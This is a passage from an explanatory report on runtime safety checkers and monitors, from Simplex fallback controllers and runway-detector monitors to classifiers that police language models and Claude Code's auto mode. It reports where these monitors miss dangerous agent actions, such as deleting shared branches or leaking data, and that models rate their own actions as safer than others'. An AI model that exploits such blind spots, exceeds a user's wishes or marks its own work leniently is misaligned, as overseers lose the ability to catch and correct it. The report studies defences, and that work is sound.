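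The study shows that loops can occur without any crash or late reply, and even after the agent has found the right answer. It provides little evidence about how often they occur in current agents, because the models all date from 2024 or earlier and each attempted each task only once under these conditions.

The study by Yu and colleagues is also weak evidence for no-progress limits. The turn limit ended the loops, and the rule of three identical calls was used only to classify the recorded runs. Yu and colleagues proposed a supervision layer with a loop detector, but their replay test of the layer used only recorded failures in which an agent had acted unsafely. The test therefore does not show how many loops the detector would stop, or how often it would interrupt useful work. For example, an agent waiting for a long calculation may have good reason to make the same status request several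 times in a row.

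## How can a simple checker make an unverified component safe to run?

Checking the content of an output is practical when it is much easier than producing the output. A small program that engineers can verify thoroughly can then check the output of a large, unverified one.

### From a sanity check to a second controller

After major surgery, some patients control their own painkillers by pressing a button on a pump. In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha treats the patient as a component that nobody can verify, since someone in pain may press the button too often and an overdose can kill. The pump has to be safe even if that happens.

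The simplest protection would be a sanity check that rejects any single dose above a fixed limit, but it would miss a series of normal doses that add up to an overdose. In a doer/checker pair, the checker does its own calculation, here the total dose over the past few hours, and blocks any request that would take the total too high. Both patterns work because refusing a dose is safe, at least for a while.

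When a machine cannot shut down in a single step, designers can add a safety executive, which collects warnings from watchdogs and checkers and then coordinates the shutdown. It might stop a motor, then close a valve, then sound an alarm.

Unlike these patterns, the Simplex architecture keeps the machine doing its job after the checker has intervened, because it adds a second, simpler controller that engineers have verified. Sha illustrates the principle with a slow sorting program that engineers have verified and a fast, complicated one that they have not. The fast program runs first, and a small verified component lets it rearrange the items but not add, change or delete any. The component then checks the order of the finished list in one pass. If the list is out of order or the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the items instead, so the result is correct whatever is wrong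 with the fast program.

This is a recovery block with a perfect acceptance test, but few tasks have such a test. When a controller steers an aircraft, there may be no way to tell whether a command is correct. Sha therefore proposes checking only whether the system would still be within its stability limits after carrying out the command. The checker rejects any command that might lead to instability and lets every other command through, even a poor one. Crenshaw (2008) describes Simplex more generally as a way to combine two algorithms so that a system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

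Sha's example from practice is the Boeing 777. Boeing gave the aircraft two different controllers, though it decided against separately written versions of the same flight software. The normal controller is complex and performs well in a wide range of conditions. The secondary one uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. When the normal controller is in use, the aircraft should stay in conditions where the secondary one could keep it stable.

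### When to switch

The switching rule depends on two sets of states. The safe set contains every state in which no harm is occurring, such as any state in which a car is not touching an obstacle. The recoverable set is smaller and contains only the states from which the verified controller can keep the system in the safe set from then on. A car heading for a wall five metres away at motorway speed is in the safe set but not in the recoverable set.

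The checker has to switch away from the unverified controller while the system is still recoverable. Because the checker runs at intervals, it also has to allow for whatever that controller does before the next check. It should therefore leave the unverified controller in charge only if the system will still be recoverable one control period later.

For example, suppose a car is travelling at 10 m/s towards a stationary obstacle. The verified controller can only brake, at 5 m/s². The brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond, and the checker runs every 0.1 seconds. The clear path the car needs is

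braking distance + reaction distance + distance until the next check
= 10² / (2 × 5) + 10 × 0.2 + 10 × 0.1
= 10 + 2 + 1 = 13 metres

With 12.5 metres left, the car is still recoverable, because reacting and braking take only 12 metres. But at the next check it would have only 11.5 metres left, and braking would no longer prevent a collision, so the checker has to brake now.

The calculation assumes that the car stays at 10 m/s until the brakes respond. If the unverified controller can accelerate at 3 m/s² during that 0.3-second delay, the car reaches 10.9 m/s and needs about 15 metres to stop. If a wet road halves the braking to 2.5 m/s², the car needs 23 metres even without accelerating. A checker that uses the 13-metre rule would be wrong in both cases, even if its code had been carefully verified.

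### What engineers still have to verify

If the design works, safety does not depend on the unverified controller. Engineers can concentrate on the checker, the fallback controller, and the sensors and actuators that these two need. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) treats the monitor, the sensors and the low-level control of an autonomous car as a small trusted base of this kind. Aviation guidelines similarly allow a function that needs Level A, the highest level of assurance, to consist of a Level C main channel and a Level A monitor (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012, *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*).

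According to Sha, this works only if faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the checker or the fallback, which is one reason to isolate them in separate hardware or memory. The fallback must also run in time and work correctly under every fault that the design is meant to tolerate.

Designers can test the design on paper by assuming that the unverified controller issues the worst possible commands at the worst possible moments. If this could cause an accident, the controller is safety-critical. This might be because the checker covers collisions but not, say, sharp turns at high speed, or because the controller can switch the checker off.

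An Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London in February 2005 had a weakness of the second sort. Two engines stopped because the tanks that supplied them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer that controlled fuel transfer produced the right commands but could not send them to the pumps. A separate unit measured the fuel levels and could warn the crew when they ran low, but the warning system used that unit only if both fuel computers had failed, and one was still classed as healthy. Littlewood and Rushby suspect that the designers added this condition to avoid false alarms, and suggest checking how the fuel is distributed among the tanks instead. That check would have revealed the problem much earlier and would probably cause few false alarms.

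### A checker that is either perfect or not

Hard inputs tend to make several programs fail at once, so engineers cannot multiply the failure probabilities of two ordinary programs to get the probability that both fail. Littlewood and Rushby found a way to avoid this problem for channels so simple that they may contain no faults.

The idea came from the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, where either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor. The main one has about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to credibly claim that it has no faults, so regulators required only that it fail on no more than one in 1,000 demands (occasions when the reactor has to shut down). The other system is hard-wired and much simpler.

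Let pA be the probability that the complex channel fails on a random demand. Let pB be the probability that the simple channel is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. Littlewood and Rushby make the pessimistic assumption that an imperfect simple channel fails whenever the complex one does. The system can then fail only if the complex channel fails and the simple one is imperfect, so

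P(system fails) ≤ pA × pB

The multiplication is valid because whether the simple channel contains a fault does not depend on the demand. When the complex channel fails, the demand is probably a hard one, so an ordinary second program is more likely to fail too. But a simple channel with no faults handles even hard demands correctly.

If pA is one in 1,000 and pB is one in 100, the system fails on at most one demand in 100,000. A second program that merely failed on one demand in 100 would not justify this figure, because it might fail on most of the demands that the first program fails on.

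In practice nobody knows pA and pB, and evidence about one can change an assessor's estimate of the other. If the complex channel fails a test, for example, assessors may suspect that the developers misunderstood the requirements for both channels. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, acknowledge that the product rule leaves this dependence between beliefs unsolved. Littlewood and Rushby deal with it by adding a probability C that both channels share a fault:

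P(system fails) ≤ C + (1 − C) × pA × pB

They suggest one in 100,000 as a cautious value for C. With the figures above, the bound rises to about two in 100,000. Reducing pA and pB to one in 10,000 each would lower the bound only to slightly more than one in 100,000, because C would then make up nearly all of it.

The claim of perfection is also hard to support. A single failure in testing disproves it, and Littlewood and Rushby would then replace the whole channel. They recommend formal verification and consider values of pB between one in 100 and one in 10,000 credible. In 2012, however, nobody had experience estimating such a probability. The argument is sounder than the one for voting, but its numbers still rest on expert judgement.

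The product rule does not cover false alarms. When a checker monitors a working controller, a false alarm comes from the checker alone, and it can be dangerous. In May 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903 were trying to recover from a series of stalls when their instrument displays went blank. The aircraft was rolling at more than 40 degrees per second. The designers of a monitor had considered such rates physically implausible and had set it to treat them as a sign of a faulty data connection, so it triggered a reset.

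That monitor met its specification. Proving its code correct would not have helped, because an implausible reading was a poor indicator of a faulty connection. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that a monitor was probably the wrong design for this system.

### Simplex with neural networks

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, used neural networks to control two machines and gave each a conventional checker and fallback. The simpler machine was a pendulum that a motor had to keep upright. Its physics is well understood, so the researchers could estimate which angles and speeds the fallback could recover from. They reduced the pendulum's state to a single number, which is 0 at perfect balance and 1 at the edge of the estimated recoverable set.

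The fallback takes over when this number reaches 1 and keeps control until the number drops below 0.1. In one test, a push disturbed the pendulum and the network drove it towards instability. The fallback steadied the pendulum and then returned control to the network.

The gap between the two limits prevents rapid switching. If the network got control back at 0.99, it might cross the limit again almost immediately, and Nesti and colleagues warn that alternating between two controllers can make a system unstable. A car needs a similar margin, so it might brake when it has less than 13 metres of clear path but return control only when it has 20 metres.

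The pendulum's checker departs from the switching rule by examining the current state instead of predicting the state one period later. Nesti and colleagues say that a guarantee requires the prediction, but they omitted it because computing time was short and their estimate of the recoverable set was cautious. Omitting it is like braking the car at 12 metres and relying on the brakes to be better than the calculation assumes. It caused no failure in their experiments. Timing was also tight, as the slowest of 10,000 measured cycles through the network took 3.98 milliseconds and the control period was 4 milliseconds.

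The other machine was a small rover that drove along a corridor. Its surroundings are harder to describe with equations, so the checker used distances from a lidar, a sensor that measures range with laser light. As the rover approached an obstacle, the checker limited its speed to 1.5 m/s, then to 1 m/s, and then stopped it. After a stop, a person had to give permission before the network could drive again. Nesti and colleagues set the distances for these steps by experiment because the wheels slipped on the floor.

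When someone threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the checker ordered a stop within 100 milliseconds. In another test, a simulated attacker doubled the network's speed commands to as much as 2 m/s. The checker slowed the rover where the walls were close, and the rover reached the end of the course without a collision or a safety stop. These demonstrations were single runs, so they don't measure how often the checker would fail.

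Aircraft engineers call the same approach run-time assurance. In *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems*, Fenn, Wilkinson and colleagues (2023) point out that it was in use before it was applied to machine learning. One of their examples is Auto-GCAS, which takes control of a military aircraft that is about to fly into the ground.

Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) applies this approach to a learned component that keeps an aircraft near the centre line of a runway. One monitor uses GPS to estimate the aircraft's distance from the line. Another finds the line in camera images with conventional edge and pattern detection, and takes over when GPS is missing or less accurate. The checker can command normal speed, slow or halt. An intermediate command such as slow avoids many unnecessary stops, because it gives the learned component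 time to improve its estimate and shortens the stopping distance. In the car example, halving the speed to 5 m/s reduces the clear path needed from 13 metres to 4.

### When the checker may use the model's output

A checker enforces what Gleirscher and Kugele call a safety property, that something bad never happens. Doing so may compromise a liveness property, that something good eventually happens. The conflict is worst when the checker has little information and can only stop the machine.

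*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) evaluated Perception Simplex, an earlier design for autonomous cars. It combines a learned driving system with an obstacle detector that applies geometry to lidar data and involves no learning. The detector is certain to find any obstacle tall enough for its distance, and this guarantee determines how fast the car can go and still stop in time. If the learned system misses such an obstacle, the checker brings the car to a full stop. But the checker has no information about lanes, so it also stops for obstacles that the car would have passed safely.

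In Synergistic Simplex, the checker gets the lane positions from the learned system. It brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, releases the throttle for one in an adjacent lane and ignores the rest. Bansal and colleagues tested each design ten times in each of two situations. They used a simulator with no other traffic and made the learned system miss a stationary obstacle every time:

| Design | Collisions, obstacle in own lane | Routes completed, obstacle in next lane |
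|---|---|---|
| Learned system alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

Safety standards normally forbid a checker from relying on unverified output. Bansal and colleagues argue that it may do so if the output comes from a function that neither feeds the learned obstacle detector nor depends on it. Lane detection meets this condition in their system. A step that prepares sensor data for the detector does not, because a mistake there could hide an obstacle from both the detector and the checker. They also exclude anything calculated from the detector's results, because this would create a loop that their proof does not cover.

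The proof also assumes working sensors and stationary obstacles, and it covers only the case in which obstacle detection is the sole fault. If lane detection is wrong too, the checker may put an obstacle in the wrong lane and fail to brake. Let f₁ be the probability that a lane fault by itself leads to unsafe driving, f₂ the probability that an unchecked obstacle fault does, and f₃ the probability that the lane fault misleads the checker. When both faults are present, the probability of unsafe driving is:

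| Design | Formula | With f₁ = 0.2, f₂ = 0.9, f₃ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Learned system alone | f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ | 0.92 |
| Perception Simplex | f₁ | 0.20 |
| Synergistic Simplex | f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ | 0.56 |

The values in the last column are invented. Bansal and colleagues call the extra risk marginal, but whether it is depends on f₃ and on how often the two faults coincide. Their independence condition does not make coincidence rare, because it requires only that neither function feeds the other. Both can use the same camera and lidar data, so one bad image could mislead both. In the experiment, a single driving model produced both the lane positions and the obstacle detections, and the tests assumed that the lanes were correct. The increase from one completed route to seven therefore measures the benefit of sharing information, but not the risk.

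In Synergistic Simplex, the checker can also send the planner the position of a missed obstacle and request a new plan, instead of braking at once. It then checks the new plan, and the fallback brakes if that plan is still unsafe. In a separate simulator, cars with this link between checker and planner completed 29 of 39 routes. The link helped only when the planner began to change lanes before the car reached the braking zone. At 10 m/s, every 0.1 seconds spent waiting for a new plan also adds a metre to the 13 metres that the car needs.

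Even a checker that doesn't use the model's output may depend on the same sensors. In the rover experiment, the network and the checker received the same lidar distances, so a faulty lidar would have given both wrong distances. Fenn and colleagues describe related problems in other designs. One proposal enlarges the box that a learned detector draws around each object to make sure it contains the whole object. This corrects an inaccurate box but doesn't help when the detector misses an object. Another proposal relaxes the safety margin in low-risk situations, but recognising those situations is itself a perception problem.

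### Retraining the model can weaken the checker

A checker's test results may not hold after the model it checks is improved. *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) explains that the share of crashes a monitor prevents depends partly on which dangerous situations the controller gets into. Suppose a monitor prevents 90% of the crashes that a controller would otherwise cause. Halving the number of dangerous situations may not halve the number of accidents, because the monitor may prevent a different share of the crashes in the situations that remain.

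For example, a controller might create 100 dangerous situations per million kilometres, of which the monitor can resolve 90. Further training might reduce those 90 to 20 but increase the ten that the monitor can't resolve to 15. The car with its monitor would then crash 15 times instead of ten, even though the controller alone would crash only 35 times instead of 100. The monitor's coverage would have dropped from 90% to 57% without any change to the monitor.

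Terrosi and colleagues looked for this effect in a simulated car with a neural network as the driver and a lidar-based emergency brake as the monitor. They saved the network at several stages of training and ran each version through the same scenarios until it crashed. They then replayed each crash with the monitor allowed to brake during the last two seconds. They found that some improvements to the network made the monitor less effective, and that extra training can make the network safer but the whole car less safe. Because the networks were still early in training, the experiment is better evidence that the effect exists than of its size in a finished product.

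Littlewood and Rushby's rule avoids part of this problem. Retraining changes pA, the probability that the controller fails, but not pB, the probability that the checker is imperfect, since a perfect checker works whatever the controller does. But a monitor known to miss some obstacles has a pB of 1, so under the rule, adding it does not reduce the estimated probability of failure below pA. Engineers using such a monitor have to test the complete car again after each round of training.

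### Tasks without a simple safety rule

Sorting has an exact test, and a car's stopping distance follows from physics, but most writing has no comparable check. A short program can check that a summary of a patient's medical record has the right length and mentions every drug on a list, but not that the summary is accurate. There is also no simple, verified program that could write the summary instead, so the fallback would usually be to give no answer or to ask a person. Another language model used as the checker would lack the simplicity on which the assurance argument depends, and would be a statistical monitor with its own error rate.

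Designers can still check what a language model does rather than what it writes. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) evaluates language models that advise chemical plant operators. A model can identify a fault correctly and still recommend something dangerous, so each recommendation must be a structured record that states the proposed action, the evidence for it, the authority it requires and a way to reverse it.

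The record then goes through pass-or-fail checks on whether it is complete, whether the evidence is valid, whether the model has interpreted the hazard correctly, whether the plant's procedures allow the action, and what the action would do physically. Failing any one check rules out the action, however good the rest of the record is. Waiting, verifying a measurement or calling a supervisor can all be correct answers.

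ADMITBench tests models and does not control a plant. Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026), in *GURU*, describe a system, built by their own company, that applies the same idea during operation. Learned models propose actions, a rules engine checks them against hard limits, and a conventional physics program makes the final decision. In one application, the share of aerodynamic simulations that ran successfully on new aircraft shapes rose from under 1% to 74%. That figure measures the system's usefulness, not how many dangerous actions the rules would stop.

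Such rules cover only what can be expressed in terms of the action. A checker can prevent an agent from deleting files outside one folder, but it cannot tell whether the user still needs a file inside it. It can limit an agent's emails to approved addresses, but a misleading email to one of those addresses would still get through. For a language-model agent, the doer/checker pair therefore works best where the permitted actions are few and even the worst of them does little harm.

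## Can a monitor tell when a learned model is wrong?

A monitor can sometimes tell when a learned model is wrong. When no short rule defines a correct output, the monitor has to rely on indirect signs of an error, such as an unusual input or an uncertain answer. These signs also appear when the model is right, so most of the monitor's alarms may be false. Some errors produce none of these signs, and the monitor misses them.

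### What a monitor can look at

The simplest monitors check whether the system is operating under the conditions its designers intended. An automatic landing system might require daylight, a fully visible runway and a position within a certain distance and angle of it. Engineers can write such limits as rules and verify them, but the rules cover only conditions that somebody listed. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) gives the example of a driving component built for use in Germany. If trips abroad make up half of its out-of-scope use, a location check that detects 99% of those trips covers 0.5 × 0.99, or 49.5%, of all out-of-scope use.

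An unusual-input monitor compares each input with the training data. Machine-learning researchers call this out-of-distribution detection. A basic monitor measures the brightness of every training image and rejects any new image that is darker or brighter than nearly all of them.

One kind of uncertainty monitor rejects an output if the highest probability the model assigns to any answer is below a limit. Another kind runs several models, or one model several times with random parts switched off, and treats disagreement as uncertainty. Neither detects a mistake that the model makes confidently every time.

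Other monitors read the model's activations, the values a network calculates between its input and its output. A "box" monitor records the range of each value over training examples that the model got right, and raises an alarm when a new input produces a value outside that range. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes a more specific check, which identifies the internal features that a landing model relies on and discards the model's estimate when they are absent, even if the image looks normal and the model's confidence is high.

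Consistency monitors compare outputs over time or between sensors. An object that vanishes for one video frame and then returns was probably there all along, and a camera and a GPS receiver should agree on where an aircraft is. But comparing outputs over time won't reveal a mistake that the model makes in every frame.

### Unusual inputs and wrong outputs

Even a perfect detector of unusual inputs would miss many errors. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with photographs brightened in steps. A network classified 93.7% of the original images correctly, then 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9% as the brightness increased. A monitor that rejected every brightened image and accepted every original would miss the network's errors on 6.3% of the originals. At the first brightness step, it would also discard about four correct answers for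 each wrong one.

They then simulated a perfect detector, using their knowledge of which images were unusual, and tested it with two networks on 27 mixtures of ordinary and unusual images. When the unusual images showed things the network had no label for, the detector usually missed more than 7% of the network's errors. It did worse when the unusual images were altered versions of ordinary ones.

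The detector probably does better on these mixtures than it would in use, because they include whole datasets of unusual images. Suppose only 100 of 10,000 inputs show something the model has no label for, and the model is wrong on all 100 and on 5% of the other 9,900. That makes 595 errors. A perfect detector of unusual inputs would catch 100 of those errors, or 17%.

Real detectors often fail to recognise unusual inputs. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a classifier learns only what it needs to separate its own categories. They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. A standard detection method, which measures how far an input's activations are from those of the training images, scored 0.537 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. The network had never needed to learn what separates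 a dog from a cat. Uncertainty is also a poor guide, because a network can give an uncertain answer for an ambiguous picture of a familiar object and a confident answer for an unfamiliar object.

One remedy is to use two scores with separate limits, one for whether the input is familiar and one for whether the answer is trustworthy. In tests reported in *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026), this helped considerably when the unusual images were very different from the training data but only slightly when they were similar. A single method is unlikely to do both jobs well. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) reports that techniques tuned to detect unusual inputs generally do worse at detecting errors.

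Engineers can measure how often a detector rejects ordinary inputs, but not what share of all unusual inputs it would catch, because they can test it only on the kinds someone has thought of.

### How many alarms are genuine?

A monitor's detection rate is the share of wrong outputs that raise an alarm, and its false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that do. For the system as a whole, the remaining error is the share of all inputs on which it accepts a wrong output, and the lost availability is the share of all inputs on which it rejects a correct one.

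Suppose a model is wrong on 1% of inputs. Its monitor catches 80% of the errors and gives false alarms on 5% of correct outputs. Over 10,000 inputs, this produces:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong output | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Correct output | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 575 | 9,425 | 10,000 |

Only 80 of the 575 alarms, or 14%, are genuine. Correct outputs outnumber wrong ones by 99 to 1, so most alarms are false even though the monitor flags only a small share of correct outputs. Improving the model lowers the share of genuine alarms further. If the model were wrong on only 0.1% of inputs, the same monitor would raise about 508 alarms, of which eight would be genuine.

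The monitor in the table is still useful. Among the outputs it accepts, the error rate is 20 in 9,425, or 0.2%, compared with 1% without the monitor. The drawback depends on what happens after an alarm. If a person reviews each alarm, they check about seven cases for every error they find, and they may stop looking carefully. If each alarm stops a machine, the machine stops 575 times. Reducing the false-alarm rate to 0.5% would leave about 130 alarms, 62% of them genuine.

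These counts treat all errors as equally serious. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose a more general version that compares the hazard in the whole system with and without the monitor. Missing a pedestrian on the road can then count for more than missing one on the pavement, and an unnecessary intervention can count as a hazard too. They call the reduction in hazard the safety gain, the remaining hazard the residual hazard, and the loss of useful operation the availability cost. Running the same simulated scenarios with and without the monitor is one way to measure all three, according to *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024). The results apply only to the model and setting tested.

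### Three monitors on a runway detector

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) sorts monitors into three groups. Operating-condition monitors check whether the system is within its intended conditions, often with extra sensors. Unusual-input monitors are restricted to the input. Model-error monitors can use anything the model produces, including activations, confidence and the consistency of its outputs. Many methods called out-of-distribution detectors therefore belong in the model-error group. Dario and colleagues separate unusual-input monitors from model-error monitors because a strange activation could come from either a strange input or a model that has misread an ordinary one.

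They built one monitor of each kind for a small network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The operating-condition monitor checked the aircraft's position and angles against fixed ranges, such as a distance of 0.08 to 3 nautical miles. The unusual-input monitor checked the image's brightness, saturation, entropy (how varied the pixels are) and number of edges. The model-error monitor was a box monitor.

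The network was trained on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways. An output counted as wrong if the network missed the runway, located it too inaccurately or reported one that was not there. In the table, the first three columns of figures are shares of all images, and the last can be calculated from them.

| Monitors | Errors caught | Errors remaining | Correct outputs rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
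|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Operating conditions | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Unusual inputs | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Model errors | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| Operating conditions and model errors | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 17.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together the monitors caught 48% of the errors, and each caught many that the others missed. Dario and colleagues take this as evidence that the three kinds complement one another. But the monitors also rejected 41% of all images, and rejecting that many at random would have caught about 41% of the errors. The model was therefore almost as likely to be wrong on an image that passed all three monitors as on an image that no monitor had checked.

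This comparison slightly understates the performance of the operating-condition monitor, which is meant to reject images from outside the approved conditions even if the network reads them correctly. The model-error monitor was the most selective, and 38% of its alarms were genuine.

Dario and colleagues also corrupted the test images with noise, fog, blur and extra brightness. With the strongest noise, the network was wrong on 82% of images. The unusual-input monitor rejected every image, while the model-error monitor caught only 6% of the errors. Noise that disrupts a network also disrupts the activations that a model-error monitor uses, so Dario and colleagues recommend filtering out unusual inputs first.

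The unusual-input monitor also made mistakes. In medium fog, it rejected 79% of images although the network was right on 74%. Under medium frosted blur, another corruption, the network was wrong on 39% of images and the monitor caught only about one in six of these errors, perhaps because this blur hardly changes the four properties the monitor measures.

Dario and colleagues conclude that the availability is still too low for safety-critical use. They chose simple monitors to illustrate the categories, so more sophisticated monitors may well perform better. They also assessed each image separately, so the results do not show how often an aircraft would have to abandon a landing.

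### What organisations monitor

Most monitoring in practice checks for drift, a gradual change in the inputs or in their relation to the right answers, rather than judging single outputs. A bank might compare this month's loan applications with those in the training data. A large difference suggests that the model needs attention, but the bank can't tell from it which decisions were wrong.

Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, reviewed 136 studies, 100 academic and 36 from sources such as company websites, tool documentation and unpublished papers. Model performance and data drift were among the most commonly monitored aspects. Comparing predictions with true answers measures performance directly, but the true answers often arrive late or never. A bank, for example, may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays. About half of the studies proposed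 monitors that need no true answers, such as ones based on uncertainty or on a second model.

Declining performance was a motivation in 28% of the non-academic studies and 13% of the academic ones, while safety violations were a motivation in 8% and 17%. The non-academic studies also mentioned a shortage of true answers nearly three times as often, and Naveed and colleagues suggest that academic work often assumes such answers are available.

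The evidence that these monitors work is thin. Only 18 of the 136 studies (13%) included an evaluation in industry or with practitioners. More than half relied on laboratory experiments or similar tests, and 32 offered no evaluation beyond a small example. In several studies, engineers must set alarm limits by hand, trading missed errors against false alarms. The review excluded language models and papers that only present a new detection method, so it is a better guide to how people monitor models than to how accurate the best detectors are.

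### Classifiers that monitor language models

The best-tested monitors for language models check for a defined category of unwanted output, such as help with making weapons, rather than for wrong answers in general. This is easier in one respect, because developers can produce examples of acceptable and unacceptable text and train a classifier on them.

An input classifier reads the user's request, and an output classifier reads the answer as the model writes it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a system at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, that evaluates each answer together with the request. A probe, a simple formula applied to the model's activations, scores every exchange with almost no extra computation. If the score is above a limit, a separate language model trained as a classifier also scores the exchange, and the system uses a weighted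 average of the two scores to decide.

Cunningham and colleagues ran the system alongside a live service for a month from December 2025. Out of every 10,000 exchanges, the probe sent about 550 (5.5%) to the second stage, and the complete system flagged about 5 (0.05%) for refusal. If every alarm from the probe had led to a refusal, refusals would have been about as frequent as alarms in the worked example. Some of the flagged exchanges may have been harmful, so the system would have wrongly refused at most 0.05% of traffic.

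An earlier system, published in 2025, refused 0.38% of traffic. But the previous generation of classifiers refused only 0.073% in tests by Cunningham and colleagues, so most of the drop from 0.38% does not seem to come from the new design.

The detection rate is harder to establish. Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe alone on about 7,000 recorded attempts to obtain dangerous information. At a setting that refused 0.1% of ordinary conversations, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded. Testers later spent about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts on the complete system and found one serious weakness. This testing showed that failures were hard to find on purpose, but it did not measure what share of harmful exchanges the system would miss in everyday use.

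### One classifier, very different detection rates

Monitoring an agent's actions is harder, because whether an action is wrong often depends on what the user wanted. Claude Code is a coding agent that can run commands on a user's computer. In its "auto mode", a classifier approves or blocks actions that the user would otherwise have to approve. Anthropic's examples of what the classifier should stop include an agent that misread an instruction and deleted branches of a shared code repository.

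The published miss rates range from under 6% to 81%. The first three rows below are Anthropic's own results, as gu-log (2026) reports them. The fourth comes from an Anthropic study described in Hyrax's *Claude Code Goes Auto-Default Aug 14* (2026), and the last from a separate stress test described in BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*

| Test | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
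|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions | – | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that exceeded the user's wishes | 17% | – |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 5.7% | – |
| Dangerous commands inserted into the work of 1,053 testers | 11% | – |
| 253 actions in the stress test | 81.0% | 19.8% |

The classifier works in two stages, and the second can overrule an alarm from the first. The first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of the real actions and missed 1.8% of the synthetic leaks. Adding the second stage reduced false alarms by a factor of about 20 but roughly tripled the misses. The 17% figure is uncertain because it is based on only 52 examples, and the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%.

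The stress test used maintenance tasks, such as cleaning up old files, and varied how precise the instructions were and how much damage a mistake could do. Some actions never reached the classifier. It missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones among the 160 that did. Another Claude model labelled which actions were dangerous, and people checked the labels, so some of the misses may reflect disagreement about what the user had authorised. The result fits a warning in the product's documentation, quoted by the developer Simon Willison, that the classifier may allow risky actions when the user's intent is ambiguous.

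A monitor that misses a lot can still be better than the alternative. The 1,053 testers caught only 13.6% of the inserted commands, while the classifier caught 89%. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode was now the default for most individual and team plans (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*). Willison would still put more trust in a sandbox that restricts files and network connections by fixed rules. A user can have both, and the sandbox limits the damage from whatever the classifier misses.

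### Judges and shared blind spots

Developers often use a judge, a language model that rates outputs against written criteria, to detect outputs that are inaccurate or incomplete rather than forbidden. A judge needs no training examples of its own, but it may make the same mistakes as the model it checks. Kohli's test included questions that all nine models got wrong. If one of those models had judged another's answers to these questions, it would probably have approved many of them.

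Models are also biased in favor of their own work. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) found that models rate their own actions as safer and more correct than identical content not presented as theirs. The effect was strongest when a model acted and rated the action in the same conversation turn. It was often much weaker when models rated outputs they had not produced, so a test on such outputs can overstate how well a model will monitor itself.

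Judges from the same family as the writer do not always show such favouritism. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a Qwen judge scored 0.840 on an identification task using text by a smaller Qwen model, while a DeepSeek judge scored 0.857. Choosing a judge from another developer does not fully solve the problem. *Chain-of-Models* (2026) notes that an external model is not automatically a good auditor and that a group of auditing models can share blind spots.

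*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) measured a bias that language-model judges share. Their ratings of how wordy an answer was had a correlation of 0.87 with its raw length, compared with 0.44 for human ratings. Averaging several judges, or reversing the order in which they see the answers, reduces differences between judges but leaves the biases they have in common. Agreement among judges cannot reveal such a bias, so developers need to compare some of the ratings with human ones.

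Monitors that use different kinds of evidence may share fewer blind spots. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores correlated less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores correlated with each other. Combining the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers. But the probe reads the activations of the model it monitors, so the two could still fail together. The runway monitor also read its network's activations and failed along with it.

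The independence of two monitors is therefore as hard to judge from their designs as the independence of two versions of a program. To measure it, developers have to run both monitors on the same set of known errors and count the errors that neither catches.

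## What is the safe state when stopping is itself dangerous?

When stopping is dangerous, the safe state is the least risky condition the system can still reach and hold. That condition varies with the situation, so the system has to identify its situation correctly, often just after something has gone wrong. Some of the best-documented cases of fallback behaviour that did harm involve driverless cars.

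### Stopping, going silent and carrying on

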